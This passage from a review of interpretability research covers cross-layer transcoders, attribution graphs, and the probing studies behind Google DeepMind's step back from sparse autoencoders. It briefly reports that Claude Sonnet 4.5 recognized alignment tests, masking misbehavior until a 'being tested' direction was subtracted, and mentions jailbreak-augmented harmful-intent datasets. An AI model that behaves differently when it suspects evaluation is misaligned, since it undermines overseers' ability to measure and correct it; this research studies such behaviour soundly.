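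The case for SAEs is weaker for steering than for describing the residual stream, because transcoders can steer too. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) changes the values of transcoder features and adds the resulting difference to the MLP's output. This method can steer only concepts that some MLP writes to the residual stream. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) proposes a transcoder that predicts the next layer's entire hidden state, which would further blur the distinction between SAEs and transcoders.

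### Replacement or addition

Paulo and colleagues advised researchers to move from SAEs on MLP outputs to skip transcoders. They also suggested considering transcoders instead of residual-stream SAEs when training several dictionaries on one model, because SAEs on neighboring layers learn very similar features. Google DeepMind only partly followed this advice. For *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues trained transcoders on every layer of the Gemma 3 models, with and without skip connections, but they also trained SAEs on the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output.

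Transcoders mostly supplemented SAEs rather than replacing them. Gemma Scope's residual-stream and attention SAEs lost little value, because a transcoder does a different job. Its MLP-output SAEs lost more, since a transcoder covers the same part of the model, has features that are at least as easy to interpret, and also shows how those features connect. This loss came from the new method, not from a new model. Dunefsky and colleagues published the method in June 2024, a month before Gemma Scope came out, and Paulo and colleagues made their comparison on Gemma 2 2B, a model that Gemma Scope covers.

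## Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder imitates one MLP, but a language model's answer usually depends on many of them. Researchers can train a transcoder for every layer and link their features, though the resulting chains are often long and repetitive. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one such set of transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen.

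*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which merges features that repeat across layers into one. The team used it to build attribution graphs, which map how the active features combine to produce the next token on one prompt.

### How a cross-layer transcoder works

The repetition probably occurs because, in many models, the residual stream gets much larger from layer to layer. Each layer rescales the stream before reading it, so information that an early layer wrote only once becomes fainter, and later layers have to write it again to keep it readable. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) need a new feature each time the information is rewritten. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

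Let x_ℓ be the input of the MLP in layer ℓ, and y_ℓ its output. The CLT computes

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

and training reduces

loss = Σ_ℓ ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c ‖d_ℓ,i‖ a_ℓ,i)

Here d_ℓ,i is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature i in layer ℓ, and λ and c are constants. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty is only slightly larger for a very active feature than for a moderately active one, which should limit the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. Multiplying by the length of d_ℓ,i serves the same purpose as fixing each feature's direction at length one in a basic SAE. All the layers have to train together because each ŷ_ℓ depends on features from every earlier layer.

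The team trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of about 21.7 percent.

### Replacing the MLPs

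A trained CLT can be used to build a "replacement model", in which attention runs as usual but the CLT's reconstructions replace the MLP outputs. Errors in early layers change the input to later layers, so they accumulate. With the 10-million-feature CLT, the replacement model's top prediction matched the 18-layer model's on about 50 percent of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Even so, a replacement model that disagrees with the original on half of these prompts is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer.

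The team therefore builds a "local replacement model" for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the numbers by which each layer rescales its input, and hold both fixed. They also correct each CLT output by adding the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction.

On that one prompt, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence for the CLT. The local replacement model is useful because its only nonlinear steps are the thresholds inside the features. The input to each feature is therefore a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model, and researchers can list those contributions.

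### A small attribution graph

An attribution graph shows these contributions. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each token, the likeliest next tokens, and error nodes, which stand for the corrections. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s × Σ_ℓ d_s→ℓ · (J_ℓ e_t)

where a_s is the activation of s, d_s→ℓ is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder vector of t. The sum runs from the layer of s to the layer just before t. The matrix J_ℓ represents the fixed attention and rescaling in between. Without J_ℓ, each term is the same dot product of decoder and encoder vectors as for an ordinary transcoder.

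A model should continue the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" with "Austin". Suppose only two features are active, "Texas" and "say Austin", both on the final token. The numbers in this example are invented.

The "Texas" feature reads at layer 10 and the "say Austin" feature reads at layer 13, so "Texas" writes at layers 10, 11 and 12 before "say Austin" reads. If the dot products for those three layers are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the "Texas" feature has an activation of 5, it contributes 5 × (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 3 to "say Austin".

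The word "Dallas" is at an earlier position, so it can contribute only through attention. Suppose it would contribute 5 to the "Texas" feature if the final token attended only to "Dallas". The recorded attention is 0.8, so it contributes 0.8 × 5 = 4. The table gives the whole graph, including the score from which the model computes the probability of "Austin".

| Receiving node | Source | Contribution | Share of the node's input |
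|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | "Dallas" token | 4 | 80% |
| "Texas" feature | Error node | 1 | 20% |
| "Say Austin" feature | "Texas" feature | 3 | 60% |
| "Say Austin" feature | "capital" token | 1.5 | 30% |
| "Say Austin" feature | Error node | 0.5 | 10% |
| Score for "Austin" | "Say Austin" feature | 6 | 60% |
| Score for "Austin" | "Dallas" token | 2 | 20% |
| Score for "Austin" | Error node | 2 | 20% |

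The contributions add up to an activation of 5 for each feature and a score of 10 for "Austin". Most of the score comes through the "say Austin" feature, which depends mainly on "Texas", but some comes directly from "Dallas".

*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes both routes in Gemma 2 2B. On this prompt, "Texas" features became active first and "say Austin" features followed, but there were also shortcut paths that skipped Texas. Anthropic's researchers also saw the Texas step in Claude 3.5 Haiku and could manipulate it.

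### Pruning and scoring

Real graphs are far bigger, with millions of edges possible even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them. They measure each node's influence by multiplying the shares along every path from it to the output and summing the products. In the example, the "Texas" feature has an influence of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. "Dallas" has an influence of about 0.49, of which 0.2 comes from the shortcut and 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.288 comes through "Texas".

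Researchers then keep the most influential nodes, up to about 80 percent of the total influence, and the edges that carry about 98 percent of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges 500-fold, while reducing the behavior explained by 20 percent. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes. Researchers label the important ones and group similar features by hand, because no automatic grouping worked well enough.

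The same shares give two measures of how much a graph explains. The replacement score is the fraction of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. Here the shortcut gives 0.2, the Texas route 0.288 and the "capital" token 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, for a score of about 0.67. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence. It is between 0.8 and 0.9 in the example. Completeness is the more lenient measure, because a well-explained step raises the score even if the path to that step begins at an error node.

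### Testing a graph by intervention

The local replacement model might reach the right output by a different mechanism from the original model. Researchers therefore check a graph by changing features in the original model. In the example, switching off "Texas" should reduce "say Austin" from 5 to 2. The contribution of "say Austin" to the "Austin" score would then fall from 6 to 2.4, and the score itself from 10 to 6.4.

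Only the predicted fall in the score for "Austin" is a real test, because it depends on how the model's own later layers respond. The drop in the "say Austin" feature is almost guaranteed, because the researchers have removed the same vectors that its encoder reads.

Ameisen and colleagues ran such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku with the sum 36 + 59. The graph had one path for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, as in 6 + 6, but it gave 91. The graph correctly separated the two paths, but it could not predict the exact answer.

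In a broader check on 20 prompts, the team switched off each feature in turn. The graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. One layer after a change, the shifts in the two models pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but after several layers they differed considerably, especially in size.

The tests in the case studies are also less strict than these checks. The researchers usually change a whole group of features at once, often reverse its activation instead of setting it to zero, and report the range of layers with the largest effect. These tests support the broad outline of a graph much better than its individual edges.

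### What a CLT costs

Most of a CLT's parameters are in its decoders. Gemma 2 2B, for example, has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers. With 16,384 features per layer, each encoder or decoder matrix has 2,304 × 16,384 parameters, about 37.7 million. PLTs need one encoder and one decoder per layer. In a CLT, features in the first layer need 26 decoders, those in the second need 25, and so on, for a total of 351.

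| Dictionary | Encoder matrices | Decoder matrices | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLTs | 26 | 26 | 2.0 billion |
| CLT | 26 | 351 | 14.2 billion |

The CLT is about seven times as large as the PLTs and several times as large as the model it describes. The gap widens in deeper models because the number of CLT decoders grows with the square of the number of layers.

Training needs still more memory. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two extra numbers for each parameter. Lindsey and colleagues store the parameter itself in 16 bits but advise keeping the extra numbers in 32 bits each. That makes 10 bytes per parameter, so the CLT needs 142 gigabytes before counting activations. The PLTs would need 20 gigabytes together, or less than one gigabyte at a time if a researcher trains them layer by layer, which is impossible with a CLT.

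The computing time is more manageable. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B on a billion tokens would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate 3,844 hours. A small research group could manage the first of these training runs.

With equal numbers of features, the CLT produced clearly better graphs than the PLTs. On one representative prompt, the graph from a 10-million-feature CLT had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for PLTs, though completeness hardly differed (0.80 and 0.78). On another prompt, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs.

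This comparison gives the CLT an advantage, since each of its features takes several times as much compute to train. The team also compared the two with equal training compute, which allows PLTs many more features. CLTs then did better on some measures and about the same on others, because they need far fewer features to reach a given level of performance. The evidence for CLTs in the work that introduced them is therefore reasonable but not overwhelming.

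### The 2025 replication

Lindsey and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on GPT-2 small. They gave the PLTs four times as many features per layer, so that both had roughly the same number of parameters, and scored the attribution graphs on 260 prompts. CLTs generally had higher replacement scores for a given number of active features, but the team described PLT performance as "not dramatically worse". CLTs also performed better on Llama 3.2 1B.

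Skip per-layer transcoders (skip PLTs), from Paulo and colleagues, were a possible way to get the benefit of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with less compute. On GPT-2, skip PLTs reconstructed MLP outputs better than plain PLTs, but their graphs were no better overall. On Llama, they had some advantage over plain PLTs, though a smaller one than CLTs had.

This is probably because the linear skip path carries forward what the earlier transcoders failed to explain. That improves the reconstruction, but the replacement score does not count influence that began as an error. A dictionary that imitates the model more closely is not always better for tracing circuits. When the team fine-tuned a skip PLT to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's, the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

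A CLT variant that saves parameters by sharing decoders between features that write to the same layer looked more promising. With a skip connection, it performed about as well as a full CLT with the same number of parameters. The team was still investigating why. If the result holds on larger models, much of a standard CLT's size may be unnecessary.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, also trained a CLT on GPT-2 small and applied it to the "greater-than" task that Dunefsky and colleagues had used to test transcoders. The CLT, described in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, had 589,824 features and a next-token match of 59 percent. Many of its features were easy to interpret, but they led to a different account of the mechanism than Hanna and colleagues' earlier study of neurons.

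The neurons in that study raised the probability of years later than the starting year, for any starting year. Some CLT features did this only in a narrow range. One was active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and mainly promoted endings from 10 to 30. Others promoted large numbers largely regardless of the starting year, so they could favor 62 after 90. The narrow features may partly reflect how they were selected, since Goodfire chose its features from a graph for one prompt, while Hanna and colleagues combined results from many prompts. Sparse training also favors specialized features, so it is hard to know how much of this behavior comes from GPT-2 and how much from the CLT.

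### Attention and the return of SAEs

Like the circuits that Dunefsky and colleagues traced, the graphs take attention as given and cannot explain it. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly links the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues found many such prompts, including multiple-choice questions, and called their graphs "essentially useless" for them.

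Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, offered a remedy four months later. An attention head, one of the units that move information between tokens, gives each pair of tokens a score:

score = x_q · (W_QK x_k)

where x_q is the residual stream at the token that is looking for information, x_k is the residual stream at a token it might look at, and W_QK is a fixed matrix. If each residual stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. Researchers can sort the pairs by size and read off the reasons for the attention.

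In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads responded to a match between features for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the feature for such names from the "Sally" token within those heads, Haiku predicted other names for an aunt instead of "Sally".

Researchers also need to know which heads carried each edge of the graph, and transcoders made this hard because an edge could connect features several layers apart. At each layer in between, information can pass through one of the heads or stay in place. With five such layers and 8 heads per layer, there are 9⁵ = 59,049 possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighboring layers, so that each edge passes through at most one head.

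This meant giving up the main advantage of transcoders, linear contributions through the MLPs. The team had also tried keeping the transcoders and adding a dictionary for attention, but errors built up from layer to layer and dominated the graphs. Within four months of publishing the CLT, Anthropic's researchers were using residual-stream SAEs, an older method, for a job that CLTs did badly, although the models they studied had not changed.

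### Errors, geometry and single prompts

Error nodes also limit attribution graphs, because they have no inputs and a path that reaches one stops there. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Adding attention did not solve this. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues found features for "correct answer" that guided attention, but error nodes hid much of how the model had computed them.

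Transcoders can also break up geometric structure, an effect Lindsey and colleagues call "shattering". Other researchers have evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. The graphs for addition contain separate features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. They can predict the same answers as the helix description, but they lose the regular arrangement that links one combination to the next. Training a larger dictionary might not help, because training optimizes for accurate outputs and the loss has no term for preserving the arrangement.

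A third restriction is that each graph covers only one prompt. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but finding a general method for adding any two numbers requires comparing many graphs. The weights of a CLT are the same on every prompt, so in principle they could reveal general rules directly. But Ameisen and colleagues found many strong connections between features that are never active together, which have no effect on the model's behavior. The team could interpret the weights mainly when they limited them to a narrow subject such as addition.

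### Skipped steps

These problems mostly leave gaps in a graph. More seriously, a CLT could give a complete explanation that is wrong. When a CLT merges seven Copenhagen features into one, it may be removing a repetition, but it could merge steps that are really different in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues noted this risk. In the Copenhagen example, the PLT graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, and the CLT graph did not.

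Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network by hand to test this. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, and its output is true if exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer checks each pair, and the second combines the results. A CLT trained on this network reproduced it perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the second layer's output directly. Anyone reading the CLT would wrongly conclude that the second layer doesn't depend on the first, when cutting the connection between the layers breaks the real network.

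The sparsity penalty encourages features to write to several layers, because writing to another layer adds little to the penalty once a feature is active. If a feature has one decoder vector of length 1 and gains a second of the same length, the joined vector has length √2, or about 1.41. Using a separate feature for the second layer would instead double the penalty.

It is less clear how often this happens in real models. On GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while active features were spread evenly across layers in PLTs. In CLT graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the output came from the first two layers. Their theory predicts this, but merging features that really do repeat across layers would also move features to earlier layers.

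*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in a later CLT for a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base. The middle layers used the most features, with a peak at layer 16 of 36, but the first layers still used more than their difficulty would suggest. The bias toward early layers therefore seems real, though its strength varies. A researcher who wants to know whether a model takes an intermediate step should probably check the CLT graph against one made with PLTs.

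### How long a CLT suite is likely to stay useful

Ameisen and colleagues wrote that PLTs or even raw neurons could replace the CLT in the same procedure, and that better methods were likely to follow. The attribution graph is therefore less tied to a particular dictionary than a CLT suite is. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public library for making the graphs. The library now accepts both CLTs and PLTs.

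Later work has used both cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders (PLTs). *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training CLTs and computing attribution graphs from them, so researchers were still building tools for the method a year after its introduction. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains transcoders on Gemma 3 4B and builds its graphs with a method adapted for PLTs.

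Methods for training CLTs are changing too. Zhuo and colleagues fixed the total number of active features per token and let training divide them among the layers. On Qwen3-8B-Base, their CLT had a replacement score of 0.617 with 20 percent fewer active features, compared with 0.589 for a CLT that used JumpReLU like Anthropic's but with a different penalty. The gain may be partly due to a weak baseline, since 41 percent of the JumpReLU CLT's features were dead.

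A fixed number of active features also simplifies efficient computation, and Zhuo and colleagues cut the time per training step by about two thirds. But the resources required still kept them from training a larger CLT. Qwen3-8B-Base has 36 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so with 32,768 features per layer, their CLT has about 94 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the model itself.

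An existing CLT is still usable, and an improvement from 0.589 to 0.617 is hardly a reason to discard it. The risk is greater for someone deciding whether to train a new suite. A CLT takes more compute to train than PLTs of the same width, and its publisher cannot improve one layer without retraining the rest, because features from all the layers jointly reconstruct the outputs. The retrained features would also need new labels. PLTs give somewhat worse graphs, but they work with the same tools and a researcher can replace them one layer at a time, so they are probably the safer choice for a suite that has to last.

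## The probing tests and Google DeepMind's decision to deprioritize sparse autoencoders

Most of the comparisons so far have been between kinds of dictionary, but in March 2025 Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAEs with linear probes, a much older technique that doesn't break activations into parts. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an SAE against, so they tested whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests.

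### How a linear probe works

A linear probe detects one concept, which the researcher has to choose in advance. For an activation x, it computes

score = w · x + b

Training on labelled examples adjusts the vector w and the number b so that activations with the concept score higher than those without it. The usual procedure is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and chooses w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Researchers have probed neural networks this way since at least 2016.

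A probe takes very little compute. The residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so a probe on it has 3,585 parameters, while a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,072 features for the same model has about 940 million. Researchers also call the probe a dense probe because it can use every number in the activation.

The usual measure of a probe's quality is the AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. Suppose a probe for harmful prompts scores two harmful prompts 5 and 2, and two harmless ones 3 and 1. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

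### The harmful-intent experiment

Smith and colleagues thought SAEs might beat the linear probe on out-of-distribution prompts, which are unlike the training data. A dense probe can pick up accidental patterns. For example, if every question in the training data is harmless, the probe might learn to look for question marks. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to do this. The researchers did not expect SAEs to do better on familiar prompts, because the linear probe learns directly from the labels.

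The harmful prompts for training came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make both groups harder to classify, the team added jailbreaks, which are texts meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse, to some harmful prompts. They also turned harmful text into harmless tasks, for example by asking the model only to count the words. The team labeled each prompt by what the user wanted, whether or not the model complied.

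The out-of-distribution set used different sources, jailbreaks and harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capital letters. There were 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

The team probed the residual stream at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Taking the highest value across all tokens generally worked best, though reading only the marker that ends the user's turn worked about as well. The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution.

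An SAE probe uses feature values instead of the activation itself. The simplest version takes one feature and treats a higher value as a sign of harmful intent. A k-sparse probe combines k features:

score = v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + … + v_k f_k + b

The team chose the features by ranking them on how much their average values differed between harmful and harmless training prompts. They also tried logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which gave similar results.

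Single features from Gemma Scope were much worse than the linear probe and could not fit even the training set. Combining five or more features closed most of the gap, and about 20 were enough to fit the training data and do well on the validation set. But these probes were distinctly worse than the linear probe out of distribution, where the team had expected them to do better. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

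### What the SAE lost

Part of the problem is that an SAE discards information. To measure this, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation x. For any probe direction w,

w · x̂ = w · x − w · (x − x̂)

so replacing x with x̂ changes the score only if the reconstruction error has a component along w. On validation prompts, using Gemma Scope's reconstructions cost only about 0.002. Out of distribution it cost 0.048, which lowers the AUROC from about 0.999 to 0.951. The probe then ranks about one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with about one in 1,000 before. With the fine-tuned SAEs, the loss was 0.039.

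This shows that some of the missing information was in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, but it doesn't explain why a small group of features generalized badly. Smith and colleagues listed possible explanations and guessed that several were true. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly. The SAE may have learned the right concepts imprecisely or missed some of them. It may also have features for accidental patterns, which a sparse probe can select as easily as meaningful ones.

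Because an SAE could not improve much on an AUROC of 0.999, the experiment could show only whether SAEs came close. It also covered only one concept in one model, so the team's conclusion depended partly on whether the result held for other concepts and models.

### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested SAE probes on 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence logically followed from another. They mostly used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

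The SAE probes used 16 or 128 features, read at the last token of the prompt. The researchers compared them with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

With so many SAEs and settings to choose from, some SAE probe will often beat the ordinary methods by luck. The researchers guarded against this with a procedure called the "quiver of arrows". For each task, they chose whichever ordinary method did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the options and repeated the process. The change in the test score is what a practitioner would gain by having SAEs available.

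With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The team had expected this because dense probes already work well when data are plentiful, so they also tested four harder conditions.

| Condition | What changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain |
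| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | No better than logistic regression |
| Shifted prompts | Test prompts altered on 8 tasks, for example by translation | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression because the validation data would have been a poor guide to the test data.

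In one failure under shifted prompts, a single feature used to detect the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase. A user would not have expected this from the feature's label, "mentions of living rooms".

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B, from the original ReLU design to Matryoshka. Newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, so two years of better reconstruction had done little for probing. This result is weaker support for Matryoshka than SAEBench gave, perhaps because the main comparison combined 16 features. If absorption moves part of a concept from one feature to several others, a probe with 16 features can recover some of what a single-feature probe would miss.

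### Max-pooling and Anthropic's result

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAEs in classifying biology-related misuse, which they reported in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They used max-pooling, which keeps each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt and helps when the evidence is spread over many tokens.

Kantamneni and colleagues argued that the comparison used a weak baseline. Anthropic's team had max-pooled the raw activations too, coordinate by coordinate. A high value of one feature may mean that a concept is present somewhere, but single coordinates of the residual stream have no such meaning, so their highest values are not very informative. A fairer baseline learns which tokens to read:

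score = Σ_t a_t (v · x_t)

Here x_t is the activation at token t. The weights a_t add up to 1 and depend on a second learned vector, so the probe can give more weight to the tokens that matter.

SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets. On 60 randomly chosen datasets, max-pooling raised this share to 19.6 percent when the baselines still read only the last token. Adding the fairer baseline lowered it to 8.7 percent. Pooling still helps SAEs a little, but more than half of the apparent advantage came from the weaker comparison.

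Smith and colleagues found that max-pooling helped little in detecting harmful intent, probably because the model had already gathered the relevant information at the end of the user's turn. Without Anthropic's dataset, nobody outside the company could check whether the better baseline would also have performed best on that data.

### Unlearning and steering

SAEs had also given disappointing results when researchers used them to change a model. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove knowledge about bioweapons by holding related features at fixed values, but this was less effective than existing methods. The way they intervened may partly explain the failure, since *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports success with a conditional version.

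*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering. *Steering LLMs?* later used supervision to select and label features, which brought SAEs close to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that *AxBench* uses as a reference. But supervision gives up one of the main attractions of SAEs, that they need no labelled data.

Later in 2025, Anthropic measured a misbehavior rate of 0 percent in alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, but the model had become good at recognizing tests. Researchers computed a direction for "being tested" from the difference in activations between a pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, the measured rate rose to about 8 percent, which shows how much a researcher could achieve without an SAE. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that SAEs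 did not beat this simple vector.

### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", by which they meant research on understanding and improving SAEs. They planned to work instead on comparing related models, on models that researchers had trained to deceive, and on models that reason at length before answering.

The Google DeepMind team expected SAEs to remain useful for exploring unexplained behavior, and said they might return to the research if its main problems became more tractable. They did not decide to stop using SAEs or advise everyone else to stop studying them. They encouraged others to work on specific faults, citing Matryoshka SAEs as a good example, instead of pursuing small gains in reconstruction. The team released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

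The probing experiment was only one reason for the decision. Smith and colleagues called its results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave other reasons in a discussion that Marks copied under the announcement. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed, and SAEs had turned out to have many faults, such as absorption and missing features. The few successes seemed narrow or contrived, or else involved discovering something unexpected. Nanda argued that if SAEs were a major advance, good uses should not be so hard to find.

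The failures were not fully independent. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote both probing studies, and Conmy co-wrote both the announcement and the unlearning paper. People who share methods and expectations can make the same mistakes. Still, these researchers had more reason than most to want SAEs to succeed, since several had built Gemma Scope.

In the announcement, the team also expressed doubts about transcoders and about crosscoders, which are dictionaries shared between several layers or models. The team thought that none of these methods was likely to transform interpretability soon, and that perhaps none ever would. Conmy included the new cross-layer transcoders in this assessment. In December 2025, Google DeepMind repeated that transcoders and crosscoders had similar strengths and weaknesses to SAEs. This judgment is based on experience, since the probing studies tested only SAEs.

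Many readers took the announcement to mean that SAEs don't work. In a September 2025 podcast interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Nanda rejected that reading but admitted to writing the post "slightly provocatively" to help shift the field's attention. In the December account, the team gave the same reason for the decision, that SAEs were useful but not useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort. The team also criticized its own 2024 work, in which it had tracked reconstruction and sparsity without knowing what a better score would let anyone do.

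It also mentioned a counterexample from Nguyen and colleagues, who had found that SAEs were better than other methods at detecting personal information in text, although other methods did better when the data were only in English.

### Whether probing was a fair test

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that sparse probing does not test whether an SAE breaks activations down well. Even if an SAE recovered every concept perfectly, a classifier limited to a few of them might not generalize better than a dense one. On this view, the experiment tested whether using only a few concepts helps classifiers generalize, and its failure should lower hopes of improving classifiers through interpretability more than confidence in SAEs.

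A commenter on the announcement made a related argument. If the model's own concept of harmful intent differed slightly from the one in the labels, an SAE that described the model correctly would do worse than a probe that had learned the human definition.

Nanda replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but a clear gap suggested the SAE had not found the right concepts. Either the model lacked the relevant concept or the SAE had missed it, and both would be bad for a tool that people hope to use to detect harm.

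Marks considered it fairer to let someone use the features' meanings to keep or remove them. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar. They had a language model rank eight features by relevance for each of three tasks with shifted prompts. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but one feature was not enough for the third. These gains were much smaller than the losses the shift caused.

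Marks seems right that probing is a weak test of how faithfully an SAE describes a model. But whichever explanation is correct, someone who needs a detector for harmful requests has a better option than an SAE, so Gemma Scope loses value for that use.

Both sides agreed that SAEs are useful for discovery, when researchers don't know what they are looking for and so have no labels to train a probe. In the December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called SAEs "pretty great" for suggesting explanations that nobody had expected. Both probing studies had used SAEs to find faults in datasets, and Smith and colleagues corrected those faults before training their probes. The corrections also helped the linear probe, so the final scores understate what the SAEs contributed. Kantamneni and colleagues later used ordinary probes to find similar faults, though existing labels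 and dashboards made this easier with SAEs.

Some researchers thought the reaction had gone too far. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga called SAEs the best attempt so far to find the concepts a language model uses, and proposed several ways to improve them. The blogger acknowledged that SAEs had not helped in their own research, which involved much smaller networks.

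### Known features and random baselines

Marks and Nanda disagreed partly about whether SAEs find the right concepts, and probing can't settle this because nobody knows what the right concepts are. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from known features. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, so their settings matched the data.

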